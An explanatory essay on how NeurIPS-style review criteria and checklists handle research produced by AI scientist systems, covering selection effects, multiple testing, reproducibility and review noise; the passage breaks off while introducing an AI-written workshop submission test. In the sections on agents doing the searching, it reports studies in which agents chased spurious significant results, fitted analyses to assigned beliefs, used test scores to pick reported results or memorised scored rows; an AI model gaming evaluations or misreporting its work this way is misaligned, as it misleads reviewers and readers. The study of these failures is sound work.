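# Are NeurIPS-style review criteria adequate for judging AI-generated research?

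## What NeurIPS asks of authors and reviewers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the three leading general conferences in machine learning, along with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers publish much of their best work at these conferences, and a conference paper counts as much as a journal article does in other fields. Volunteer reviewers read each submission, score it on a short list of qualities and discuss it with one another and with the authors. An area chair, usually a more senior volunteer, then recommends acceptance or rejection. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML 2026 involved more than 24,000 papers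 and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

NeurIPS wrote its criteria for papers whose experiments people had chosen, run and remembered. Reviewers now also apply them to AI-generated research, meaning work in which an AI system did most of the experimenting, analysis and writing. A reviewer in the 2026 round, scheduled from 29 May to 25 June, has a stack of papers and perhaps a few hours for one in which an AI system chose the experiments, ran them and picked which ones went into the tables. The reviewer sees a PDF with nine pages of main text and, at the back, a checklist that the authors have filled in. This section is about how well the criteria serve that reviewer.

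AI-written text has reached the conference. NeurIPS ran a detector called Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view and need not report experiments. The detector flagged AI-generated text in every part of the paper for 273 submissions (28.2%). This result concerns prose and doesn't measure how many experimental papers came from an AI system.

### What an AI scientist system does

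An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries a research project from an idea through experiments to a finished paper. Designs vary, but in a typical run, a person supplies a topic or question, often with some starting code. The system generates candidate ideas, searches the literature and drops ideas that appear to have been published already. It then plans and codes a first experiment, runs the code and uses the error messages to fix what failed.

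Once something works, the system varies the settings, datasets or parts of the method, often building on whichever variant has scored best so far. When the budget runs out, it selects results, draws figures, and writes the text and reference list in the conference's template. Some systems finish by prompting a large language model (an "LLM reviewer") to review and score the draft, then revising the paper in response. A person may check every stage or none.

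The full history of an AI-generated research project is in its trace log, the record of the system's prompts, actions, runs and outputs. The reviewer normally sees only what the writing stage produced. Papers on human projects also leave out most of the history, but a human author was there and can tell a reviewer why the team dropped one dataset or how many settings it tried. The person who submits an AI-generated paper may have to look that up in the log, which is possible only if someone kept it.

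### The four criteria

For 2026, NeurIPS has reviewers judge main-track papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality.

To judge quality, reviewers consider whether the work is technically sound, theory or experiments support the claims, the methods are appropriate, and the project is finished or still in progress. They also consider whether the authors are "careful and honest" about the strengths and weaknesses of their work.

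Clarity covers how well a paper is written and organised, and whether it properly informs the reader. NeurIPS adds that a "superbly written" paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results.

To judge significance, reviewers ask whether researchers or practitioners will use the ideas or build on them. They look for a better way to do a difficult task, a demonstrable gain in understanding, or unique data, conclusions or approaches.

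New insight into existing methods or a well-argued combination of known techniques can count as original even without a new method, provided the authors explain, with citations, how the work differs from earlier work.

A reviewer can judge clarity from the PDF alone. Judging significance and originality also requires knowledge of the field, which a good reviewer already has. Quality is harder to judge because much of it depends on what happened before anyone wrote the paper: which runs failed, whether the evaluation code measured the right thing, and how the reported result was chosen. This was also true of research by humans, but reviewers could assume that someone with a reputation at stake had watched the experiments.

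Reviewers score each criterion from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), then give the paper a separate overall score from 1 to 6. In its 2026 main-track handbook, NeurIPS reserves a 6 for a "technically flawless" paper with groundbreaking impact. A 5 is for a technically solid paper with good-to-excellent evaluation and reproducibility, a 4 is a borderline accept, and a 3 is a borderline reject. A 2 is for a paper with, for example, technical flaws, weak evaluation or inadequate reproducibility. A 1 is for a paper with problems such as well-known results or unaddressed ethical issues.

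Reviewers also give a confidence score from 1 to 5. Only those who choose 5 declare that they carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Those who choose 3, "fairly confident", acknowledge that they did not. NeurIPS thus openly accepts that a reviewer may recommend a paper without having carefully checked its details.

Reviewers also interpret the criteria according to the paper's contribution type. Authors choose one of five types at submission, and neither they nor the reviewers can change it later. Most papers fall under General, where the questions above apply unchanged.

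For Theory papers, quality means above all correct proofs. Reviewers should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results, but NeurIPS does not expect them "to verify every line". They should not mark a theory paper down for having no experiments. A Use-Inspired paper must start from an existing need outside the NeurIPS community, and its methods, data and metrics must fit that need. Reviewers should expect unfamiliar datasets and comparisons with the non-machine-learning methods practitioners already use.

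Concept & Feasibility papers present highly novel ideas that are too large for one paper to validate. The bar for significance and originality is high, and the authors must still strongly support whatever they claim. (The handbook's shorter description includes the phrase "preliminary results", which sounds more lenient.) Negative Results papers face the same bar. The authors must explain why the experiment failed, through analysis, careful experiments or proof, and the result must contradict something people widely believe.

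NeurIPS has no contribution type for AI-generated research, so such a paper is submitted under one of these five. Under the Negative Results rule, a failed experiment is not enough for a paper by itself. That is sensible for a conference with limited space, but an AI scientist system can produce hundreds of failed experiments, and reviewers will see most of them only if the authors mention them in a paper about something that succeeded.

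### Where soundness sits

Soundness means that the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. NeurIPS includes it in the quality score, alongside completeness and candour, rather than scoring it separately. A paper may therefore receive a 2 for quality because its analysis is wrong or because the authors submitted a good project too early.

ICML's 2026 reviewers give separate scores for soundness, presentation, significance and originality. The soundness score covers the technical claims, the research methodology and the support for the central claims. ICML reminds reviewers that soundness is "distinct from impact", so a modest paper can be fully sound, and reviewers should hold an exciting one to the same standard. In 2025, ICML also asked reviewers to specify which proofs, experimental designs and parts of the supplement they had checked, so an area chair could see how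 much checking lay behind a score. The 2026 form no longer has these fields.

On the 2024 form, ICLR reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution. ICLR's 2026 guide treats soundness as one of four questions behind the recommendation. The question is whether the paper supports its claims, including whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous.

Scoring soundness separately is probably better for AI-generated research. Language models can easily produce fluent writing, so fluency is weak evidence about the experiments. A separate soundness score gives reviewers at least one part of the review where the prose should not count.

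### The paper checklist

The checklist grew out of two earlier reforms. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeurIPS began a reproducibility programme in 2019, with a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a reproducibility checklist. In 2020 it added broader impact statements and an ethics review process. The 2021 program chairs merged these concerns into a single list and built it into the LaTeX template, so that authors would see the questions while writing. Their stated aim was to get authors to think about problems, hopefully address them, "but at least document" them. They wanted to burden authors as little as possible, and they framed most questions in terms of transparency, meaning whether authors had described something rather than whether they had done it well.

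The checklist in the 2026 NeurIPS template has sixteen items. Authors answer yes, no or N/A to each and justify the answer in a sentence or two.

1. **Claims.** Whether the abstract and introduction match the paper's actual contributions and scope.
2. **Limitations.** Whether the authors discuss them, including strong assumptions and tests on only a few datasets or runs.
3. **Theory.** Whether every theoretical result comes with its assumptions and a "complete (and correct) proof".
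4. **Reproducibility of results.** Whether a reader has the information needed to reproduce the main experiments, with or without the code.
5. **Data and code.** Whether both are openly available, with instructions down to the exact command and environment.
6. **Experimental setting.** Data splits, hyperparameters (the settings that researchers fix before training) and "how they were chosen".
7. **Statistical significance.** Error bars or equivalent information.
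8. **Compute.** The type of hardware, memory and running time behind each experiment.
9. **Code of ethics.** Whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which covers harms from the research process and from its results.
10. **Broader impacts.** Positive and negative effects on society.
11. **Safeguards.** Precautions for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse.
12. **Existing assets.** Credit, licences and terms of use for other people's code, data and models.
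13. **New assets.** Documentation for whatever the authors release.
14. **Human subjects and crowdsourcing.** The instructions that participants received, and their pay.
15. **Ethics-board approval.** The risks to participants, and whether an institutional review board or its equivalent approved the study.
16. **LLM usage.** Whether the authors describe their use of large language models where it matters to the core methods.

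The wording of items 7 and 8 matters for automated work. Under item 7, authors state whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other suitable information about statistical significance. They may answer yes if at least the experiments that support the main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should name the source of variation that the error bars capture, such as the data split or random initialisation, explain how they calculated the bars, and state whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error.

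All of this concerns the runs the authors report. Item 7 does not cover how many other experiments they tried, or whether they chose what to report after seeing how the candidates scored (post-hoc selection). Item 6 comes closest, since authors should say how they chose their hyperparameters. But a system that also varied the method, the dataset and the metric has made many choices that are not hyperparameters.

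Item 8 covers failed runs, but only through the compute they used. Under its guidelines, authors should give the compute for each individual run, estimate the total, and disclose "whether the full research project required more compute" than the reported experiments. NeurIPS gives preliminary and failed experiments as examples of this extra compute. Authors need not say how many unreported runs there were, what each one tested or how it came out. The sentence "the full project used more compute than the experiments reported here" would satisfy the wording, however many runs the system had discarded.

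ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used by conferences on natural language processing, derives largely from the 2021 NeurIPS list and is worded more strictly. Its questions predate AI scientist systems but suit them rather well. Authors must report the computational budget for all experiments, "not just the final runs". They must also state whether a result comes from a single run, an average, or the best of several random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run). And they should report the results of hyperparameter searches, even those that they stopped early or that did not lead to their best result.

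Beygelzimer and colleagues hoped the NeurIPS checklist would make authors attentive to gaps they might otherwise have missed, and it was not designed as an audit. Their aim assumes an author who ran the experiments and can remember them when prompted. But an AI scientist system that writes in the NeurIPS template can also fill in the checklist. The same process then produces both the paper and the checklist answers, so a system that has misdescribed an experiment in the text may well misdescribe it again in the checklist.

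### What gives the criteria force, and what limits it

Some of the rules have consequences. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the accepted paper, so a false answer stays public. NeurIPS also warns authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to item 1, or on a "no" to item 4 from a paper with experiments. The descriptions of the overall scores mention reproducibility and evaluation, so a reviewer can lower a paper's score for weaknesses in either.

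Answering "no" to a checklist question is generally not a ground for rejection. The template gives an example of an acceptable reason for omitting error bars, which is that they would have required too much computation. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution. This leniency is reasonable because a student with one graphics card cannot always repeat an experiment ten times, and penalizing an honest "no" would encourage people to answer "yes" falsely. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations. The template makes no distinction between the student and a system that has already done hundreds of exploratory runs, though the computation excuse is weaker for the system.

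NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code and data in a ZIP file of up to 100 megabytes, but reviewers need not open it. For those who choose to run the code, the handbook recommends an isolated environment for safety. The NeurIPS template advises authors to treat the appendix as "optional reading" too, and to keep critical experiments in the main text. For most papers, then, the review is a judgement of nine pages of text, figures and tables. Experiments on the review process have found a good deal of noise in these judgements.

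### The 2026 rule on agents and LLMs

The 2026 NeurIPS handbook lets authors use any tool they wish to prepare and write a paper. But they should describe how they used agents (language models that take actions such as running code) or LLMs in implementing the method if that use is "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". The handbook's example is a paper about using an LLM as a search heuristic. Authors need not mention spell checking, grammar suggestions, editing help or "basic code assistance".

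It is unclear how this applies to AI-generated research. Suppose an AI scientist system invents a new training method for image classifiers, tests it and writes the paper. The finished method contains no language model. On a narrow reading, the system is not a component of the approach, and the authors may leave it out. Item 16 of the checklist supports a broader reading. There NeurIPS refers to the "core methods in this research", and exempts authors from declaring an LLM only if they used it for writing, editing or formatting and it did not affect methodology, rigour or originality. A system that designed the experiments plainly had such an effect. The broader reading seems better, but the handbook's example suggests that its drafters had a different case in mind, and an author could follow the narrow reading in good faith.

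ICLR's disclosure rules are clearer. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, where authors must disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. ICLR only recommends disclosing some other uses, such as drafting parts of the paper. Its 2027 guidelines make the AI-use statement compulsory but keep the reproducibility statement optional, so reviewers will learn if an AI system designed the experiments but may not learn how to repeat them.

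NeurIPS holds human authors responsible for everything in their paper, including all text, figures and references, whichever tool produced it. Invented citations violate the Code of Conduct. Agents and LLMs cannot be authors, because authorship means taking responsibility. The 2025 rule was the same in substance, "Only humans are eligible to be authors," though that policy mentioned LLMs but not agents. Every AI-generated paper at NeurIPS therefore has at least one human author, who has vouched for experiments they may never have looked at.

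All of these rules depend on people reporting their own conduct. There is some evidence on compliance, but only from reviewers. ICML 2026 assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned all LLM use, and 22.5% of them later told Dudík in an anonymous survey that they had used an LLM anyway. Authors who used an AI scientist system have a stronger motive to stay silent, since disclosure might get their paper rejected.

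### Reproducibility and ablation

People use "reproduce" for at least three activities that need to be distinguished when research is AI-generated. A *rerun* means running the released code again. A *replication* means testing the claim with independent code or data. A *process rerun* means running the AI system again from the original question.

Suppose an AI scientist system reports a new method that raises accuracy on a benchmark by one percentage point, but the evaluation code has a bug that leaks test data into training. Rerunning the code will produce the same gain. A replication has a good chance of exposing the bug, because somebody else writes the code. Neither a rerun nor a replication would show how much the finding depended on luck. To learn that, someone would have to start the system ten times from the same question and count how often it arrives at the same finding. If it does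 so only once, and reports a different winning method in each of the other nine runs, the published result looks much more like a product of selection.

The NeurIPS criteria cover the first two activities. Item 5 supports reruns by covering the exact commands and environments. Item 4 and the clarity criterion support replication by calling for enough description that an expert could rebuild the experiment without the authors' code. Nothing on the form or the checklist covers a process rerun, and until recently there was no reason to include it, because human researchers can't start a project over without remembering their first attempt. An AI system can, as long as its underlying model remains available, though it will rarely take the same path twice because language models choose their words partly at random. An outsider would need the original prompts, the model version and preferably the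 trace log to attempt a process rerun. NeurIPS doesn't require any of these as artifacts (the usual term for anything released with a paper that lets others check it).

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. If a new method changes both the loss function and the learning schedule, the authors test each change on its own. Without ablations, a reader may learn that the full method beats the baseline, the existing method it competes with, but not why. The risk is greater when a system has accumulated modifications by keeping whatever raised the score, since some of them may do nothing.

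Most experimental papers contain ablations, and reviewers routinely ask for them, but the official documents barely mention them. The word is absent from the four criteria and from all sixteen checklist items. It appears once on the review form, in the guidance for the "Questions" field, where NeurIPS gives an ablation study as an example of an experiment that a reviewer might suggest. In the same sentence, NeurIPS cautions that authors may lack the computing power to run significant experiments at short notice. Authors can report new results in their response, but the decision is still based on the original submission. An author could therefore answer "yes" to every applicable checklist item without having run an ablation, and only custom or an alert reviewer would prevent this.

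## What error bars miss when a system tries many experiments

The error bars that satisfy item 7 of the checklist usually come from random seeds. Suppose a paper reports five training runs of the same image classifier, differing only in the seed, with accuracies of 80.3, 79.6, 80.9, 79.5 and 80.2%. The mean is 80.1% and the standard deviation is about 0.57 points. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of five gives a standard error of the mean of about 0.25 points. A reader can judge from these figures how much the result would vary if somebody trained the same classifier again.

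The error bars are calculated only from this classifier's five numbers, so they would be the same whether it was the only classifier the authors tried or the best of three hundred.

Error bars computed from different seeds can also miss variation within a single idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write many programs for the same machine-learning idea and ran each with three seeds. Between 69% and 83% of the programs, depending on the group of runs, scored exactly the same on all three seeds, so their error bars would have had zero length. Yet among programs that an LLM judged faithful to the idea, scores had a standard deviation of about one point.

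### The arithmetic of many attempts

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. If someone runs k independent tests and no effect is real, the chance that every test comes out clean is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^k

which is already 64% at k = 20.

Machine-learning papers more often report a best score than a p-value, and then it matters how large the false gain is. Suppose k variants of a method are equally good, with the same true accuracy μ, and each measured score carries independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The highest of the k scores has an expected value of

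μ + σ × c_k

where c_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants or tests (k) | Chance of at least one false positive | c_k | False gain if σ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The false gain grows slowly after the first few attempts. Trying ten variants already produces about three-fifths of the false gain from trying a hundred.

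Suppose an AI scientist system tries a hundred variants of a classifier, all with a true accuracy of 80.0% and run-to-run noise of 0.5 points. The best single run should show about 81.25%. The system's paper can then report a gain of 1.25 points, with correct code and a number from a real run, even though no variant improves on the 80.0% baseline.

This gain disappears if the system retrains the winner with five new seeds and reports only those results, since the expected mean is then 80.0%. It does not disappear if the system instead gives every variant five seeds from the start and picks the highest mean. The noise in each mean is then 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points, so the winner's mean should be about 80.56%, with a standard error near 0.22. Its error bar would not overlap with that of a baseline at 80.0% with the same standard error, and the authors could still truthfully answer "yes" to item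 7.

Rerunning a selected variant with fresh seeds does not help if it was selected because of noise in a finite test set. With 1,000 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. A variant may do well because those 1,000 images happen to suit it, and it will keep that advantage under any seed unless it is tested on new data.

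If a hundred variants had independent errors of this size, the winner's score would overstate its accuracy by about 3.2 points. The real figure is usually lower, because all the variants are tested on the same items and similar models get many of the same items wrong. An unusually easy set of items raises all hundred scores together without changing which variant wins. Selection inflates the winning score only through errors that differ between variants. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, this inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9 it falls from 3.2 points to about 1.0.

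The example also assumes that all variants are equally good. If some are better than others, the winner's lead reflects real improvement as well as luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the real fraction of the winner's lead over the average as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of their individual noise. If both are 0.5 points, half the lead is real.

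### What happens when agents do the searching

A hundred attempts is realistic. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six AI research agents, giving each a budget of 100 optimization steps per task in each round.

Hu and Tang measured the false gain directly. They had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small selection set, and then tested the results on 600 items not used for selection. In a study whose design they had fixed in advance, the final selection-set score overstated accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. They also found false gains in GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer. Starting from its own best program and selecting on 16 items, GEPA showed gains of 25 points on two tasks where the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. These were fairly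 small models editing instructions, so the false gains may differ in size for agents that write code and design experiments.

The problem looks worse with p-values. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time. By the first formula, it would take about 15 independent tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, but so does asking for a publishable paper.

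The main counterevidence comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Their agents worked on eight machine-learning datasets for up to several hundred iterations each, seeing only a validation score after each attempt. Scores on a hidden holdout set tracked the validation scores closely throughout, and no overfitting appeared. They favour the explanation that good machine-learning strategies are short. They compressed each agent's strategy into 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which leaves little room for the quirks of a particular validation set. They then gave the compressed strategy to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent matched the original's performance to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

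These results conflict less than they seem to. For the classification tasks, Bertran, Roth and Wu used validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.6 points with 5,000 examples and 10 points with 16, so we should expect a small false gain in their study and a huge one in the other. Their agents also found real improvements that were much larger than this noise. A claimed gain of half a point on a test set of a thousand items is harder for a reviewer to judge, and neither study gives much reason to trust it.

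The reassurance also depends on what the agent can see. When Bertran, Roth and Wu gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means, validation performance was more than 10% better than holdout performance at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Even without such prompting, the candidate with the best validation score often doesn't have the best test score. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised agents' medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

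### A test set used once

The simplest remedy is to set some data aside and score the chosen method on it only once, after all the searching is finished. This requires enough spare data and someone to enforce the limit. If a system changes its method after a disappointing test score, its test set has become a validation set. This risk is real, since *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that two AI scientist systems used test scores to decide which experiments to report.

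The set-aside data can be fairly small if the aim is only to correct a large bias. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items the search had not used, at a tenth of the search's cost. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

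Telling the agent that a held-out split exists may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent memorized the rows it was being scored on, and stopped after the researchers added a paragraph disclosing the split.

A test set can also be reused safely if less of it is revealed. In one version of their experiment, Bertran, Roth and Wu told agents only whether each new model beat the best so far. These agents did as well as those that saw full scores. Because the feedback revealed so little about the test set, the researchers could calculate valid 95% confidence intervals for every improvement. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, the intervals extended between 0.6 and 2.5 points either side of the score. A conference or benchmark host could give feedback this way, though it would have to keep the test data away from the system.

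### Correction for multiple tests

The standard correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With a hundred tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0005 to be significant at the 5% level. The correction works only if the count includes every test that was run, even those left out of the paper.

ZayxShawn (2026) points out in *PACE* that the number of tests in an open-ended agent run isn't known at the start, and a strict correction for multiple tests may throw away real gains. PACE replaces the correction with a betting rule, which compares a new candidate with the current version on the same items and ignores every item that both get right or both get wrong. The rule starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate at each remaining item. The system accepts the candidate if the stake ever reaches 20. A candidate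 that is no better than the current version has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however long the betting goes on.

In a test with one real improvement hidden among noisy proposals, the usual keep-if-better rule falsely accepted proposals 30% to 42% of the time, while the betting rule never did. But the 5% guarantee covers each candidate separately, so a hundred useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. Hu and Tang tested three other statistical acceptance rules in their main study, and none improved on keep-if-better over complete runs, partly because stricter rules rejected real gains.

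Agents sometimes apply corrections for multiple testing unprompted. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this did not solve the problem, because the agent had decided which tests to count after looking at the data. A reviewer who sees "Bonferroni-corrected" in an AI-generated paper should therefore ask which tests the correction covered.

### Performance by search budget

Authors can report the search instead of correcting for it. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing the single best score with a curve of the expected best validation score after 1, 2, 3 and so on up to B trials. The calculation uses trials that authors have already run. If F(v) is the fraction of trials that scored v or less, the chance that n random trials all score v or less is F(v)^n, which gives the expected maximum for each n.

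The curves can show that the better method changes with the number of trials. On a sentiment classification task, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple method, beat a neural network for up to about ten trials and lost to it beyond that. A paper that gave its own method fifty trials and the baseline five could report either one as the winner, depending on which method was its own. Dodge and colleagues also looked at fifty papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found none that reported everything they recommended. ACL Rolling Review's checklist draws on their work.

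Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, later showed that the estimator is biased, tending to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. A more basic problem for AI scientist systems is that the formula assumes the trials are independent random draws, whereas an agent usually builds each experiment on the results of the last, so its hundredth trial isn't exchangeable with its first.

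A more recent method evaluates the whole search. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the performance to expect on new data from a given tuning procedure at a given budget. Their protocol freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search. It then repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result, and calculates confidence intervals that account for the selection. In tests with eleven open-weight models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default settings. However, the intervals apply only to the search that was run, so researchers would have to rerun the search to learn how much the results would differ.

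### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Preregistration has long been required for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many well-known findings failed to replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) says that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results.

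Vaccaro's proposal concerns experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, but much of it also applies to research that agents conduct. Authors would register the exact model version and the full text of every prompt, and disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. To show why this matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to sway a later estimate. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

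*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that automated research systems register each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before testing it. This would take one automatic call in the pipeline, so the usual objection that preregistration adds paperwork hardly applies. Current systems rarely do anything similar. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists preregistering the main comparison and disclosing all attempted tests among the steps that systems most often omit.

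Preregistration is weaker when experiments are fast, because a system could run its whole search, register the winning comparison and rerun it as a supposed confirmation, all within a day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use a language model's output as data, since anyone can run a released model before registering a plan. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that does not exist yet. An AI scientist system could similarly register its final comparison on data it cannot access, which would serve as a held-out test set.

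### The objection that people search too

Human researchers also try many things and report what worked, so it may seem unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard. Vaccaro cites a large psychology replication project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 29 human teams tested one hypothesis on the same football data, and 20 found a significant effect while nine did not.

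Human researchers have a better record in machine learning. They have tuned models against the same public benchmarks for years. When others built new test sets for two of the most popular, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scores fell but most of the improvements carried over. Bertran, Roth and Wu report that a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting. One likely reason is the correlation between similar models.

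The same arithmetic applies to human researchers, so a rule that required only AI systems to count their experiments would be hard to defend in principle. But AI systems have made it much faster and cheaper to try many analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and choose one to report. Each such analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Trying a hundred specifications used to take a person weeks, and the tedium crudely but usefully limited how many people tried.

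Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. The agents tended to report results that matched their assigned beliefs, even after the researchers had scrambled the data to remove any real relationship. The researchers then sent summaries of 160 of the analyses, about as detailed as a typical published paper, to an AI reviewer, which found no major methodological error in 86% of them. On a sample of 40, most of the human experts who checked each analysis agreed in 78% of cases. Most of the analyses were defensible on their own, so reviewers scoring soundness from the paper would usually have missed that the agents had selected results to fit their beliefs.

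Trace logs are also new, since human teams seldom keep a full record of what they tried. Miao and colleagues could see from their agents' logs that agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round and diverged over the next nine. They also propose an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many alternative analyses. When they applied it to an earlier study of human teams, 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5%.

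Gunsilius and colleagues use a form of process rerun to correct p-values. They rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks significant. One agent that explicitly tried to restrain its search still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result looked significant as when it didn't. In simulations, adjusting for this ratio brought the false-positive rate down to near 5%. The method needs many repeat runs. It also assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing early results, which a reviewer cannot check from the PDF.

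## AI-written papers sent through real review

Several developers have tested their AI scientist systems by submitting the systems' papers to a conference or workshop. The test is appealing because reviewers apply their usual criteria and, in the better-run versions, do not know which papers are AI-generated. An acceptance is stronger evidence if a second set of reviewers would also have accepted the paper, and if the developers had few papers to choose from.

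### How much of an acceptance is luck

NeurIPS has twice measured how often reviewers agree by having two independent committees judge about a tenth of its submissions. In 2014, when the conference was called NIPS, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (25.9%), according to *The NIPS Experiment* (2014). In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) describe giving 882 papers to two committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. Their totals imply the following split.

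| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If each had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. Reviewing reduced disagreement by only 12.1 percentage points compared with random selection. Of the two committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

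When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs why they had disagreed, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, estimated in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective.

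A more selective prize isn't more reliable. The 2021 committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights, and agreed on three. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), a later formal analysis, also suggests that greater selectivity would make decisions more arbitrary. The 2021 figures are getting old, since NeurIPS now receives more than twice as many submissions, but they are still the standard reference. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), a simulation of AI conferences from November 2026, takes its noise level from them.

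With this much noise, submitting more papers makes at least one acceptance more likely, just as repeated significance tests make a false positive more likely. If each paper has an independent 14.9% chance, five papers give a 55% chance of at least one acceptance and ten give 80%. These figures overstate the chances of very poor papers, because many papers in the NeurIPS experiment were close to the acceptance threshold. But even if each paper's chance is only 2%, a developer who submits 50 has a 64% chance of being able to announce that its system has passed peer review at a top conference.

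Developers can also choose which papers to submit. If they generate 50 manuscripts and send only the best one, the reviewers see a single submission. This isn't dishonest, and the chosen paper may be better than the rest. But if it is accepted, we learn about the system and the person who chose the paper, and very little about the other 49.

### The AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR workshop

The best-documented test took place in 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic collaborators submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR workshop on negative and unexpected results. The organisers and the ICLR leadership had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated and could opt out of reviewing them, but did not know which ones.

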